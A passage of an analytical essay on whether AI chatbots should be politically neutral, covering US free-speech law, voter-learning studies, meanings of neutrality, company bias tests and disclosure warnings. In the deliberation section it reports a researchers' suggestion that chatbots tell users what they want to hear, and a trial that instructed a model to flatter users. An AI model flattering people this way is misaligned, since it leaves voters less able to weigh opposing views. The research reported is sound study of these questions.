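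Barthold also argues that the companies have rights as editors, relying mainly on the US Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could filter, rank or label their users' posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. A majority still said that a platform is editing when it selects and ranks posts for its main feed, much as a newspaper does when it fills its pages, and that Texas may not override those choices to correct the mix of viewpoints. Barthold thinks that a provider edits in the same sense when it picks training data, sets the goals of training and writes guardrails. He has a stake in the issue, since by the time of the panel he worked for NetChoice, the trade group that had brought the case.

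If a model's leaning came from web text that nobody at the company selected for its politics, it may not be an editorial choice. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in a separate opinion in *Moody*, asking whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Barthold replies that Jackson Pollock did not know where all his paint would land, and that nobody doubts the law protects his paintings. That reply may succeed in court, but it creates a political problem for a provider, which can't easily tell a judge that a leaning is its own expression while telling voters that it was an accident.

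Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered the question in a lawsuit that a mother brought against the chatbot company Character.AI after her son died by suicide. *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that the judge let the company rely on its users' right to receive information but was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeal court has reviewed the judge's decision. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI was still contesting the point in another federal case in October 2026. Neither lawsuit is about political answers.

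A San Jose court added to the uncertainty in August 2026 when it denied motions by several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a hostile account, says the ruling protects a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. If other courts extended that distinction to chatbots, a refusal to discuss a party might have more protection than a recommendation to vote for it.

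Even a clear win for the providers would leave part of the critics' case unanswered. A newspaper that misleads its readers about a party's tax plan may be within its legal rights and still treat them badly. The free-speech argument limits what a state may do about a leaning, and in this form it limits only the American state. Voters may still have a complaint against the company. The listener's interest also supports providers less than Barthold suggests. A voter who asks what the parties propose has an interest in hearing each one's best argument, and a slanted answer may leave it out. The defender can fairly reply that the same voter would lose more if the government stopped her from asking.

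### The danger of state control

The governing party has a stake in every election, so it is a poor judge of whether an answer about its rivals is fair. According to Communications Daily (2024), the majority in *Moody* warned that letting a state burden some speech to advance its own viewpoints would "enable it to control the expression of ideas". The EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that without constitutional protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Barthold compares a state-controlled model to a Soviet library whose books officials could rewrite quickly and silently.

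The defender can also argue that a rule meant to protect voters from a shared political leaning could create one, because if the regulator misjudges what is fair, every chatbot in the country has to make the same mistake. A company's misjudgment affects its own users, and other companies may make different mistakes.

The examples in this argument tend to come from dictatorships, but democracies offer gentler ones. A German government agency publishes the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting-advice website, and few Germans regard it as propaganda. Britain's impartiality rules for broadcasters have not given ministers control of the evening news. A defender of the argument can accept the German case, because an agency that adds its own website to the choices on offer doesn't control what anybody else publishes. The British case is harder for her, because it suggests that a regulator at some distance from ministers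 can enforce a standard of fairness without writing the answers.

Private and state control can also mix. The American campaign against "woke AI" pressures companies that still write their own rules, and voters see only the result. Defenders take this as a reason for stronger speech rights, but it is at least as good a reason to want to know when a provider has changed its defaults and who asked it to. The fear of state control is a strong argument against letting officials draft or approve political answers, but a much weaker one against milder rules.

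### What people learn from chatbots

Many people sensibly don't learn much about politics, because it takes time and one vote almost never decides an election. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) starts from this old problem and argues that chatbots are more likely than voting advice applications to reach the voters who know least. If so, chatbots could make an electorate better informed even with answers no better than what was already online.

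In Luettgau and colleagues' survey, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks. The question covered any British political issue, so 13% is best read as an upper limit on how many sought help with their vote. When the survey asked people which sources they had used to find out about politics, 9% named chatbots and 54% named television.

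Luettgau and most of the other researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The team also ran trials with 2,858 people. In the main trial, 1,147 participants rated 16 statements, half of them true and half false, on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid policy. Each participant then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), and rated the statements again. The two topics each person did not research served as the comparison.

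Researching with a chatbot or with search made people believe true statements more and false ones less. The gap in belief between true and false statements widened by 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, and this gain differed by only 0.02 between the two tools. Chatbot users also finished sooner, in about 18 minutes on average against 20. The data support a slightly weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that the two tools inform people to the same extent. The plausible range for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, which extends in both directions past the 0.05 they had decided beforehand to treat as negligible. Search could be ahead by about a third of the average gain, or chatbots by half of it. The trial does count against the fear that chatbots leave people believing more falsehoods.

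In a further trial, instructing the chatbot to persuade or flatter users had no detectable effect on which facts they believed. The researchers caution that they tested one country, four issues and short sessions, and left out models known for a strong political slant. In its public summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute notes that a search engine lists several sources, while a chatbot gives one fluent answer.

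Researching a topic changed participants' opinions as well as their beliefs about facts. They agreed more with progressive statements about the topic and less with conservative ones, and the shift was almost the same with chatbots as with search. A defender can say that replacing search with a chatbot didn't change the political effect. A critic can say that search may itself be slanted, which would make it a poor standard of neutrality. The facts on these four topics may also have favoured progressive conclusions, and the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

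In most other experiments, too, people learned about as much from a chatbot as from a search engine. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, ran two American survey experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help and about as much as people who used Google. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, asked 194 people to research questions such as whether schools should require uniforms, half with GPT-5 mini and half with a search engine. They found no significant difference in how many new arguments people could list or how well they reasoned, although a sample of that size could miss a moderate difference. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen also cite a much larger study with a different result. Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, found that people who relied on a model's summaries gained shallower knowledge than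 people who searched.

Because the chatbot tied with search, its benefit depends on what the voter would otherwise have done. It saves about two minutes for a voter who would have searched, and gives one who would have done nothing whatever benefit research offers. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, provides some evidence that chatbots encourage people to learn more. In October 2024, 1,463 California voters received either the official guide to a ballot measure or a chatbot that answered from that guide. The chatbot group did 18% better on in-depth questions and no better on basic ones. They were about half as likely to be highly confident of a wrong answer, and 73% more likely to explore other measures. A week later, without either tool, the two groups scored the same on a similar quiz. The chatbot had no clear effect on how people voted.

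BallotBot took its facts from a state text written to be impartial, so its success may not carry over to a general chatbot with its provider's defaults. The people who know least may also not be the ones chatbots help most. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot version of a voting advice application and found that daily chatbot users had more than twice the odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge than people who rarely or never used one. Jaidka and Furniturewala's *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* found that chatbots can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

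### What the defence has to show

If users had a real choice between models that lean differently, and could tell the difference, there would be much less reason to worry about domination and correlated influence. Small effects on voters would greatly weaken the complaints about equality and self-determination. Defenders have some reason to expect small effects, because earlier research found that even deliberate campaigning moves few voters.

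A net gain in knowledge is the weakest defence if it stands alone. Take the invented electorate of 50 million again, with 10 million people consulting one chatbot. Suppose it helps 3% of them, or 300,000 people, notice that they were about to vote against their own views, and they switch between parties A and B in equal numbers. Suppose its leaning also misleads 2%, or 200,000 people, into switching from B to A. Then 100,000 more people vote in line with their views than before. But the corrections cancel out between the parties, while the mistakes all favour A, so the margin still moves 0.8 points towards A. Party A can therefore win an election that it would have lost if the chatbot had only informed people.

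## The case for a duty of political neutrality

If a chatbot's mistakes helped every party equally, they would rarely decide an election. The provider could get closer to this by keeping the chatbot's answers neutral, which would not require state control over speech. It is less clear why a company should owe voters neutrality when the newspaper *The Sun* did not.

One reason for a duty of neutrality is that companies have led their users to expect it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens with "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction", and the company adds that people can learn from its product only if they trust it to be objective. Readers of *The Sun* in 1992 knew which party it supported, but a company that asks people to trust its chatbot as impartial gives them a reason to be less wary of its answers. It should therefore make the chatbot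 as impartial as it led them to expect. This argument holds even if the chatbot moves few votes, but it doesn't apply to a provider that openly sells a partisan chatbot.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) give broader reasons for neutrality in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, and these would apply to a partisan provider too. Neutrality respects people's freedom to make up their own minds. It also suits politics, where reasonable people disagree and nobody can be sure who is right. Many universities and news organisations that serve the whole public already accept a similar restraint.

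### Five meanings of neutrality

People who agree that a chatbot should be neutral may still want quite different things from it. Suppose a chatbot has 300 words to answer the question "Should our country introduce a national climate levy?" The levy is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide that would make petrol and heating more expensive. The chatbot is asked this in two countries, and in both, 45% of the public and 80% of economists favour the levy. The first country has two parties, A, which supports the levy, and B, which opposes it. The second has fifteen parties. Nine of them, with 45% of the vote between them, support some form of levy, four with 50% oppose it, and two with 5% have no position.

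*Abstention* means refusing to take part. A chatbot passes the test if it declines every question of this kind, whichever party or policy it concerns. The number of parties makes no difference, because nobody gets an answer. Abstention mainly hurts voters who have few other sources. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that Americans were much more likely to ask Claude for help with a decision in judicial races and ballot measures than in better-known contests.

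*Equal space* means giving each side the same number of words. With two parties, each gets 150 words. With fifteen, each gets 20, so the levy's supporters get 180 words in total and its opponents only 80, although the opponents won more votes. Dividing the space evenly between supporters and opponents gives each group 150 words, but it hides the difference between a party that would return the money to households and one that would spend it on nuclear power.

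A researcher can test for *symmetric treatment* by asking the chatbot for a speech in favour of the levy and a speech against it, then checking whether the two are equally good. If the speeches instead defend each party's own plan, two parties give one pair to compare and fifteen give 105 (15 × 14 / 2). Symmetric treatment has little bearing on the original question, however, because the person who asks it has not taken a side. A chatbot could write equally good speeches for both camps and still recommend the levy to everyone who asks for advice.

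*Matching opinion* means that each position appears in the answers in proportion to its support among experts or the public. A researcher can check this by asking the question many times and comparing the answers with a survey. The result depends on which survey is used, not on the number of parties. Matching the economists would give the case for the levy 240 of the 300 words, while matching the public would give it 135.

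*Equal effect* means that the answers do not shift support from one side to another. Only an experiment can test this, by comparing people who consult the chatbot with similar people who do not. In the two-party country, A's share of the vote must not change. In the fifteen-party country, fourteen parties' shares must not change, and the fifteenth then cannot change either because the shares add up to 100%.

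No answer can satisfy all five. Abstention gives the case for the levy no words, while equal space gives it 150 and the economists' view gives it 240. Equal effect can also conflict with symmetric treatment. Suppose users already know that a levy would raise fuel prices but not that the government could return the money to them. Equally good arguments for and against the levy would then increase support for it, and the provider could prevent this only by deliberately weakening the case for the levy.

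Equal effect comes closest to what worries people about elections, since a voter whose party loses cares about votes, not how many words each party was given. But it would be a strange duty to impose, because a chatbot would violate it by correcting a widespread false belief that helped one party.

### Approximating an impossible ideal

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible in principle. A position halfway between left and right is still a political position. Silence tends to favour whoever is already stronger. For example, silence about the levy would favour the existing law, under which nobody pays it. Even the ideal of neutrality reflects a commitment to tolerance, which some political movements reject. Nobody could confirm that a provider had achieved neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a designer's real intentions are hard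 to know.

They also point to technical obstacles. A model picks up leanings in training. It also chooses its words partly at random, so it can be balanced on average and still lopsided in the one answer a particular voter reads.

This argument shows that no answer is neutral in every sense, but some kinds of neutrality are achievable. For example, a company can make its chatbot refuse nearly every question about a referendum. Fisher and colleagues themselves accept that *neutrality of justification* may be possible, which requires only that the reasons for a rule do not assume that one way of life is better than another. A provider could defend its political defaults this way even if some parties gained from them.

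Fisher and colleagues think neutrality can be "a matter of degree", a phrase they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz, so they propose eight ways to approximate it. For a single question, a model can refuse to answer, avoid the question by offering a related fact, present every reasonable viewpoint, or take a side and label the answer as slanted. Across all of a model's answers, the provider can treat every user alike, match each user's own politics, or publish the biases it has measured. Across the market, people can choose among models with different slants.

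All eight have drawbacks. A model that avoids a question about school funding by stating its current share of the budget may seem to endorse that share. Labeling a slanted answer does not remove the slant. Presenting every reasonable viewpoint requires someone to decide which viewpoints are reasonable, and it can make a poorly supported claim look as credible as a well-supported one.

The most serious objection is that these techniques do not all approximate the same thing. Write M(*x*|K) for a model's answer to question *x* when it has information K about the user. Treating everyone alike means that

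M(*x*|K) ≈ M(*x*|L)

for any two users, whatever K and L reveal about their politics. Matching each user's politics means that a left-wing user and a conservative one should get different answers. If both policies count as steps towards neutrality, a provider can choose whichever suits its business and describe the result as approximately neutral.

A partial reply is that people can often judge which of two chatbots is more neutral without knowing what perfect neutrality would be. If a chatbot jokes about Republicans but refuses to joke about Democrats, handling both requests the same way makes it more neutral. Such comparisons can support a duty to remove particular asymmetries, but they can't settle whether a provider should give Germany's parties equal space or space in proportion to their votes.

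Fisher and colleagues also tested four models of the time on several kinds of American political question, after deciding which technique suited each kind. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints on 99.3% of political opinion questions, whereas R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side on about 21% of them. On questions about the rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the researchers wanted a plain answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints 69% of the time. GPT-4o matched the researchers' choices best overall, but it also classified all the answers, including its own, and a small human check of its labels found only 75% agreement.

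### What the companies promise

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic treats abstention as the normal way to be neutral. OpenAI's test penalises a model for refusing a political question without a valid reason, for dismissing or amplifying the user's political view, and for presenting a political opinion as its own. It also penalises leaving out a perspective where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", unless the user asked for only one side.

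Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out similar rules. Claude should not volunteer political opinions, and it should use neutral terms where it can. On request, it should make the best case for most viewpoints, in words their supporters would recognise as their own. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should describe several perspectives, and it should be factually accurate on every topic. These rules apply to Anthropic's own products, but businesses that build on Claude may give it a political perspective, within Anthropic's usage policy.

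Some of Anthropic's wording shows its American origins. In one statement Anthropic has used in training, the model aims to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. That makes sense in the United States, where the two words roughly divide the main parties, but in Germany the best-known liberal party is the pro-business Free Democrats, who have governed with both the centre-right and the centre-left.

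### How they test themselves

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions for its test, five on each of 100 topics taken from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural disputes. The five questions range from an emotionally charged liberal version to an emotionally charged conservative one. On immigration, the charged liberal question includes the phrase "racist border militarization", the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded", and the neutral one is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. A version of GPT-5 graded each reply from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

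The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. These scores are low, though even the replies OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. All the models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but did worse on charged ones, especially liberal ones. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, finds a mismatch between the company's talk of objectivity and what its paper describes. Much of the test does concern manner, such as whether ChatGPT echoes an angry user.

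OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias, but that total includes recipes, homework and computer code. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 0.51% of American Claude conversations in one week were about elections or voting. If ChatGPT's traffic were similar and all its biased replies were on those subjects, about 2% of its election answers could be biased (0.01 / 0.51) without contradicting OpenAI's estimate.

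Anthropic tests whether a model treats opposing political requests alike. It wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request for an essay defending Democratic health policy paired with one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. A Claude model judged whether the two replies were similar in depth, effort and strength of evidence. It also recorded how often the tested model acknowledged the other side and how often it refused.

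In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Claude's lead over GPT-5 may partly reflect the test setup, because Anthropic tested Claude with its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Harrison (2025) reports that prompting can move many models to a more neutral stance, which more users trust.

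Using Claude as the grader raises a worry about favouritism. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, while people grading a similar set agreed with one another only 85% of the time. Where the two models disagreed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed although one reply was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Claude graded such pairs more strictly, which especially affected Llama 4's score. Even a computer-graded test of symmetric treatment therefore depends on a judgement about whether a polite reply that avoids the request counts as help.

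Newer Claude models score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published that September, describes another run on 1,350 pairs. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% and refused 2.1% of requests, compared with 94.9% and 5.1% for Mythos 5. Most of the gain came from humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

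In October Anthropic announced an even-handedness score of 99% for its three 5.5 models. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, reported in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that it could find neither the number of prompt pairs behind that score nor the name of the grader. In the site's own test of 36 pairs, a judge from outside Anthropic rated the answers of two Claude models as even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. That broadly supports Anthropic's claim, but 36 pairs are too few to distinguish a true rate of 99% from one of 95%.

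The high scores are good evidence that Claude helps Democrats and Republicans equally well when they ask for opposing things. They are weaker evidence about its political defaults, because most of the requests already specify a side. The test also scores single replies to short requests, so it would miss a slant that builds up over a long conversation. OpenAI's neutral questions come closer to testing defaults, but the company left out web search, which supplies much of what a chatbot tells people about a current campaign.

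Outside tests can produce very different results. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) found that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every American question. But *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reports that GPT wrote mostly neutral and balanced texts on Swedish issues. The two tests used different questions and tasks, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they show that a claim of neutrality means little unless neutrality is defined.

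For voters outside the United States, the main gap in the companies' tests is the choice of questions. Anthropic acknowledges that it focused on American politics and did not assess other countries. OpenAI tested in American English and found in early results that the main forms of bias were similar elsewhere. That is plausible for a habit such as presenting opinions as the model's own, but it doesn't show how a model should handle Germany's constitutional limit on government borrowing, which no American party platform discusses, or how many of Brazil's parties an answer should mention.

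### Deliberation as a standard

The companies' tests grade the text of an answer. DeliberationBench, a test by Hewitt and colleagues, instead measures how answers change readers' views, and it does not require that change to be zero. Its standard is the *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then answer the survey again. The difference between the two surveys is an estimate of how the wider public's views would change if people had time to think.

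A chatbot does well on this standard if it moves its users in the same direction as deliberation does. If deliberation increased support for the climate levy, a chatbot could increase it too and still meet the standard. People on both sides could accept the standard without first agreeing on the levy.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, energy, voting rules and AI chatbots from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each person one topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of participants discussed their topic with the model. The others discussed travel, to show how far opinions would move without a political conversation.

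Among people who discussed questions of American policy, 44% thought the conversation had changed their views. Individual answers to these questions moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, though part of that is the normal variation when people answer a question twice. Across proposals, the average shifts tended to be in the same direction as those in the deliberative polls, and the researchers found no such pattern in the travel group. This suggests that much of the chatbots' influence came from information and reasons, although a different process could have produced similar shifts.

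The six models changed people's opinions in very similar ways. This is reassuring about any one company's slant but less so about correlated influence, since a person who used Grok 4 instead of GPT-5 would have shifted in much the same direction.

Deliberation in the original polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the chatbot conversations hardly changed it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, while a stranger with opposing views would argue back. Their experiment did not test this explanation, but if it is right, rules against a model challenging people's views could remove part of what makes deliberation valuable. One of Anthropic's training statements describes pushing people to challenge their own perspectives as "not my place".

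A model can also match the polls overall and still slant its answers on a single issue. Six of the twelve topics were about chatbots, all the participants were American, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. The briefing materials also had to be written by someone, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that no such process is free of bias. The Stanford laboratory behind the method has run more than 150 deliberative polls, so German or Brazilian versions are feasible, but they would need repeating as the issues changed. They would also have to cover parties, because the existing test covers policies but not how to vote.

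### The American order on neutral AI

Governments have also started to set neutrality standards. The American order against "woke AI", which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful about facts, acknowledge uncertainty and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for such judgements or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay to remove its system.

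The order's only example of the "ideological dogmas" it forbids is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it says includes ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. A rule that singles out one side's ideas does not itself look neutral. Schaul reports that the order made Democrats fear AI would start tilting to the right.

The order's practical requirements are milder. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put both conditions into their contracts and to collect documents from vendors, including acceptable-use rules and a technical description of the model. Vendors must also give users a way to report answers that break the conditions. Under the order, a company can meet its duty to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. Neither the order nor the budget office's guidance sets a pass mark or explains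 what a neutral answer about a climate levy would contain.

The order does not cover the chatbot a German voter uses at home, and a company can sell American agencies a separate version. Keeping the versions apart is easy if the company only needs to change the system prompt. Training separate models costs far more, so a company that changed its training to comply would have good reason to use the same model in every country. There is little evidence that this has happened. Anthropic has trained Claude on statements about political even-handedness since early 2024, more than a year before the order, though it published its large automated test about four months after it.

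American ideas of neutrality probably spread more through the companies' own tests. If a provider adjusts a model until it treats Democrats and Republicans alike, people in every country get a model balanced around American disagreements, which can fit other countries' politics poorly. In 2003 Norway passed a law requiring public limited companies to give each sex about 40% of their board seats, and the minister who had pressed for it was a Conservative. In the United States the same policy would look like a left-wing diversity measure.

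### Due impartiality in broadcasting

Broadcasters have had legal duties of neutrality for decades, usually covering one country's parties at a time. British law requires *due impartiality* on matters of political controversy. Ofcom, the regulator, defines "due" as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme", and its code does not require equal time for every view. During election campaigns, broadcasters decide how much coverage to give a party by looking at its past and current support. In the fifteen-party country, this would mean dividing the 300 words roughly by votes, with about 135 for the parties that support the levy, 150 for those that oppose it and 15 for those with no position.

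French broadcasters use two standards to divide speaking time among presidential candidates. Early in the campaign, a candidate's time depends partly on the strength of her support. Once the official campaign begins, every candidate gets the same amount. Both rules are reasonable, and a chatbot could follow either, but a company in San Francisco has no obvious basis for choosing between them on behalf of French voters.

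Impartiality rules do not protect false statements. In 2018 Ofcom found that the BBC had broken accuracy rules when a radio programme failed to challenge statements about the climate by Nigel Lawson, a former finance minister. A British broadcaster can therefore treat global warming as a fact and the climate levy as an open question. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly call for balance only on matters with several legitimate viewpoints or no consensus.

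Ofcom allows a station to achieve balance across a series of linked programmes, because the audience can follow the whole series. This part of the broadcasting model does not suit chatbots, because each voter reads only her own conversations. Even if a provider showed that its answers balanced out over a thousand conversations, a right-leaning answer to somebody else would not correct the left-leaning answer she received.

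Enforcement differs even more. Anyone who thinks a British programme was unfair to a party can complain to Ofcom, which can examine the recording, publish its reasons and fine the station. No comparable outside body judges the companies' tests for political bias. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own definition of it, chose the questions and used one of their own models as the main grader.

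## The case for disclosure and user choice

A provider that cannot prove its chatbot is neutral could tell voters how the chatbot leans and make it easy to get a different answer. People who favour this approach usually accept Fisher and colleagues' argument that complete neutrality is impossible. If every chatbot leans somewhere, a company can't keep a promise of neutrality, and it would treat its users better by disclosing its chatbot's leaning.

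In 1870, almost 90% of the American city dailies that covered politics advertised their connection to a party, according to research that the political economist Andrew Hall cites in *AI's Political Architecture*. Readers knew a paper's leaning and could buy a rival the next day. Chatbot users get no such signal. As Exler and colleagues note, people can catch an invented fact by looking it up, but this doesn't work for bias. For example, an answer about a climate levy can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out one side's best argument.

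### Four kinds of disclosure

The most direct method is a notice in the conversation. Under an answer about the levy, for example, the chatbot could add that it tends to favour such measures. The voter could then discount the answer or ask for the case against the levy. A party that opposes the levy could quote the notice in its campaign, and a regulator could use the chatbot to check that the notice appears. Chatbots do not yet reliably disclose even when their sources are partisan. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that, in an audit by the company NewsGuard, 48.2% of 168 election answers from seven chatbots cited at least one partisan site that resembles a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sites, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. A notice can become a formality,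 as in Hungary, where disclaimers preceded voting advice.

A provider can also publish its behaviour rules and system prompts. Few voters would read them, but party staff would. They could check for instructions that hurt their party, such as one to mention only parties already in parliament, and compare each version with the last. A regulator could treat the rules as a promise and test the chatbot against them. Laurentia Romaniuk, who works on model behaviour at OpenAI, accepts the principle. "You have to be willing to share how you're steering the model," she said, according to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. Dated versions would make it much harder for a company to rewrite a system prompt quietly before an election, which was the central worry about domination. But the rules only describe what the company intends. They would not show a leaning that the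 model absorbed from web text, and a voter who reads an instruction to be even-handed may trust the answers too much.

Published measurements of a model's leanings in each country would let voters choose between chatbots as they choose between newspapers. A German party could see how often a model agrees with its positions, and a regulator could track changes between versions. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a public dashboard of this kind, based on how Americans rated 24 models on American topics.

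However, a score should be published with its method, because the result can depend on how the model is tested. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the test in which Schaul found that ChatGPT's model gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question. With Schaul's instructions, the result was similar. Without the 30-word limit on answers, the share of left-only replies fell to 62%, and without any added instructions it fell to 34%. A single score also doesn't show what a model won't discuss. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, mapped which views 28 models would endorse, stay neutral on or refuse to endorse. Many leaned left by default, but DeepSeek's models were very restrictive in what they would discuss, while Google's Gemini models were the most expansive. Knowing this would help voters find the arguments their chatbot avoids.

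Researcher access means giving outside researchers material such as anonymised political conversations and older versions of a model. Voters benefit only indirectly, but a party that suspects unfair treatment could ask a university to investigate, and a regulator would get evidence from real use. *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer* argues that automated monitoring has to mirror real conversations to produce meaningful results, and has to continue as models change. Access would also let outsiders check a company's other disclosures. Hall thinks companies should not grade their own models for bias, partly because automated ratings often differ from Americans' judgments of the same answers.

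### Who notices a leaning

Hall and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, collected the ratings behind the dashboard. More than 10,000 Americans compared models' answers to 30 political questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. According to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), they saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies.

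In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans for their own position on issues such as gun control, and then whether they approved of a chatbot's answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval of GPT-5.4's default answers averaged 0.72 among people on the more liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the more conservative side. Claude, Gemini and Llama leaned the same way, though less strongly. Grok 4.1 scored almost equally with the two groups, at 0.61 and 0.60, although Grok had been the most left-leaning of the major models in Hall's ratings from late summer 2025. The two studies used different versions and measures, so Grok may not have changed as much as this suggests. But a voter who relied on the older rating could easily have misjudged the newer model.

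People in these studies were judging whether the answers were biased or whether they approved of them, which users rarely do in ordinary conversation. Most people who had used chatbots for political information before the 2024 British election thought the chatbots were neutral. Disclosure would therefore tell many users something they don't already believe.

### Whether warnings work

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when people hear that a chatbot is biased against their party. In December 2025 and January 2026 they recruited 2,144 Americans online, with quotas for party, age and sex. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that orthodox academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves affordable housing. Participants rated their agreement with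 the belief from 0 to 4, discussed it with GPT-4.1 for three rounds, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

Before the conversation, the researchers randomly gave each participant one of four screens. One group saw a blank screen. Another read that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to balance them. A third read a light warning that ChatGPT had learned from material skewed towards the opposing party, so Republicans read about a liberal skew and Democrats about a conservative one. The last group got a strong warning, which added facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and saw a photo of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and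 saw a photo of him with Trump.

With no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points. It fell by 0.93 points after the light warning and 0.86 after the strong one, so the light warning made the chatbot 23% less persuasive and the strong one made it 28% less persuasive (plausible range 16% to 40%). The strong warning also cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general notice had no detectable effect, although a general warning gave some protection in the AI literacy experiments mentioned earlier.

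The strong warning worked on supporters of both parties. Its estimated effect was larger for Democrats, but the difference could easily be due to chance. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found no clear difference by strength of partisanship, hostility to the other party, prior trust in AI or self-reported knowledge of the topic. People who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued back more, so they were still paying attention.

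This is a mixed result for disclosure. The chatbot had the same instructions in every group, yet it became less persuasive whether participants read that it leaned left or right. They were reacting to an accusation they could not check, so a false accusation from a politician might reduce the chatbot's influence just as much. The warnings also helped preserve beliefs that most economists think are wrong, and slightly lowered people's general trust in chatbots as a source of reliable information.

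Such indiscriminate distrust would do some harm in the invented electorate of 50 million, where a chatbot helped 300,000 people vote in line with their own views and misled 200,000 into switching to party A. A warning that weakened both effects by 28% would reduce those numbers to 216,000 and 144,000. The margin would move by 0.58 points instead of 0.8, but the net number of people voting in line with their views would rise by only 72,000 instead of 100,000. A better notice would reduce the influence of the chatbot's slant without reducing the influence of the facts it provides.

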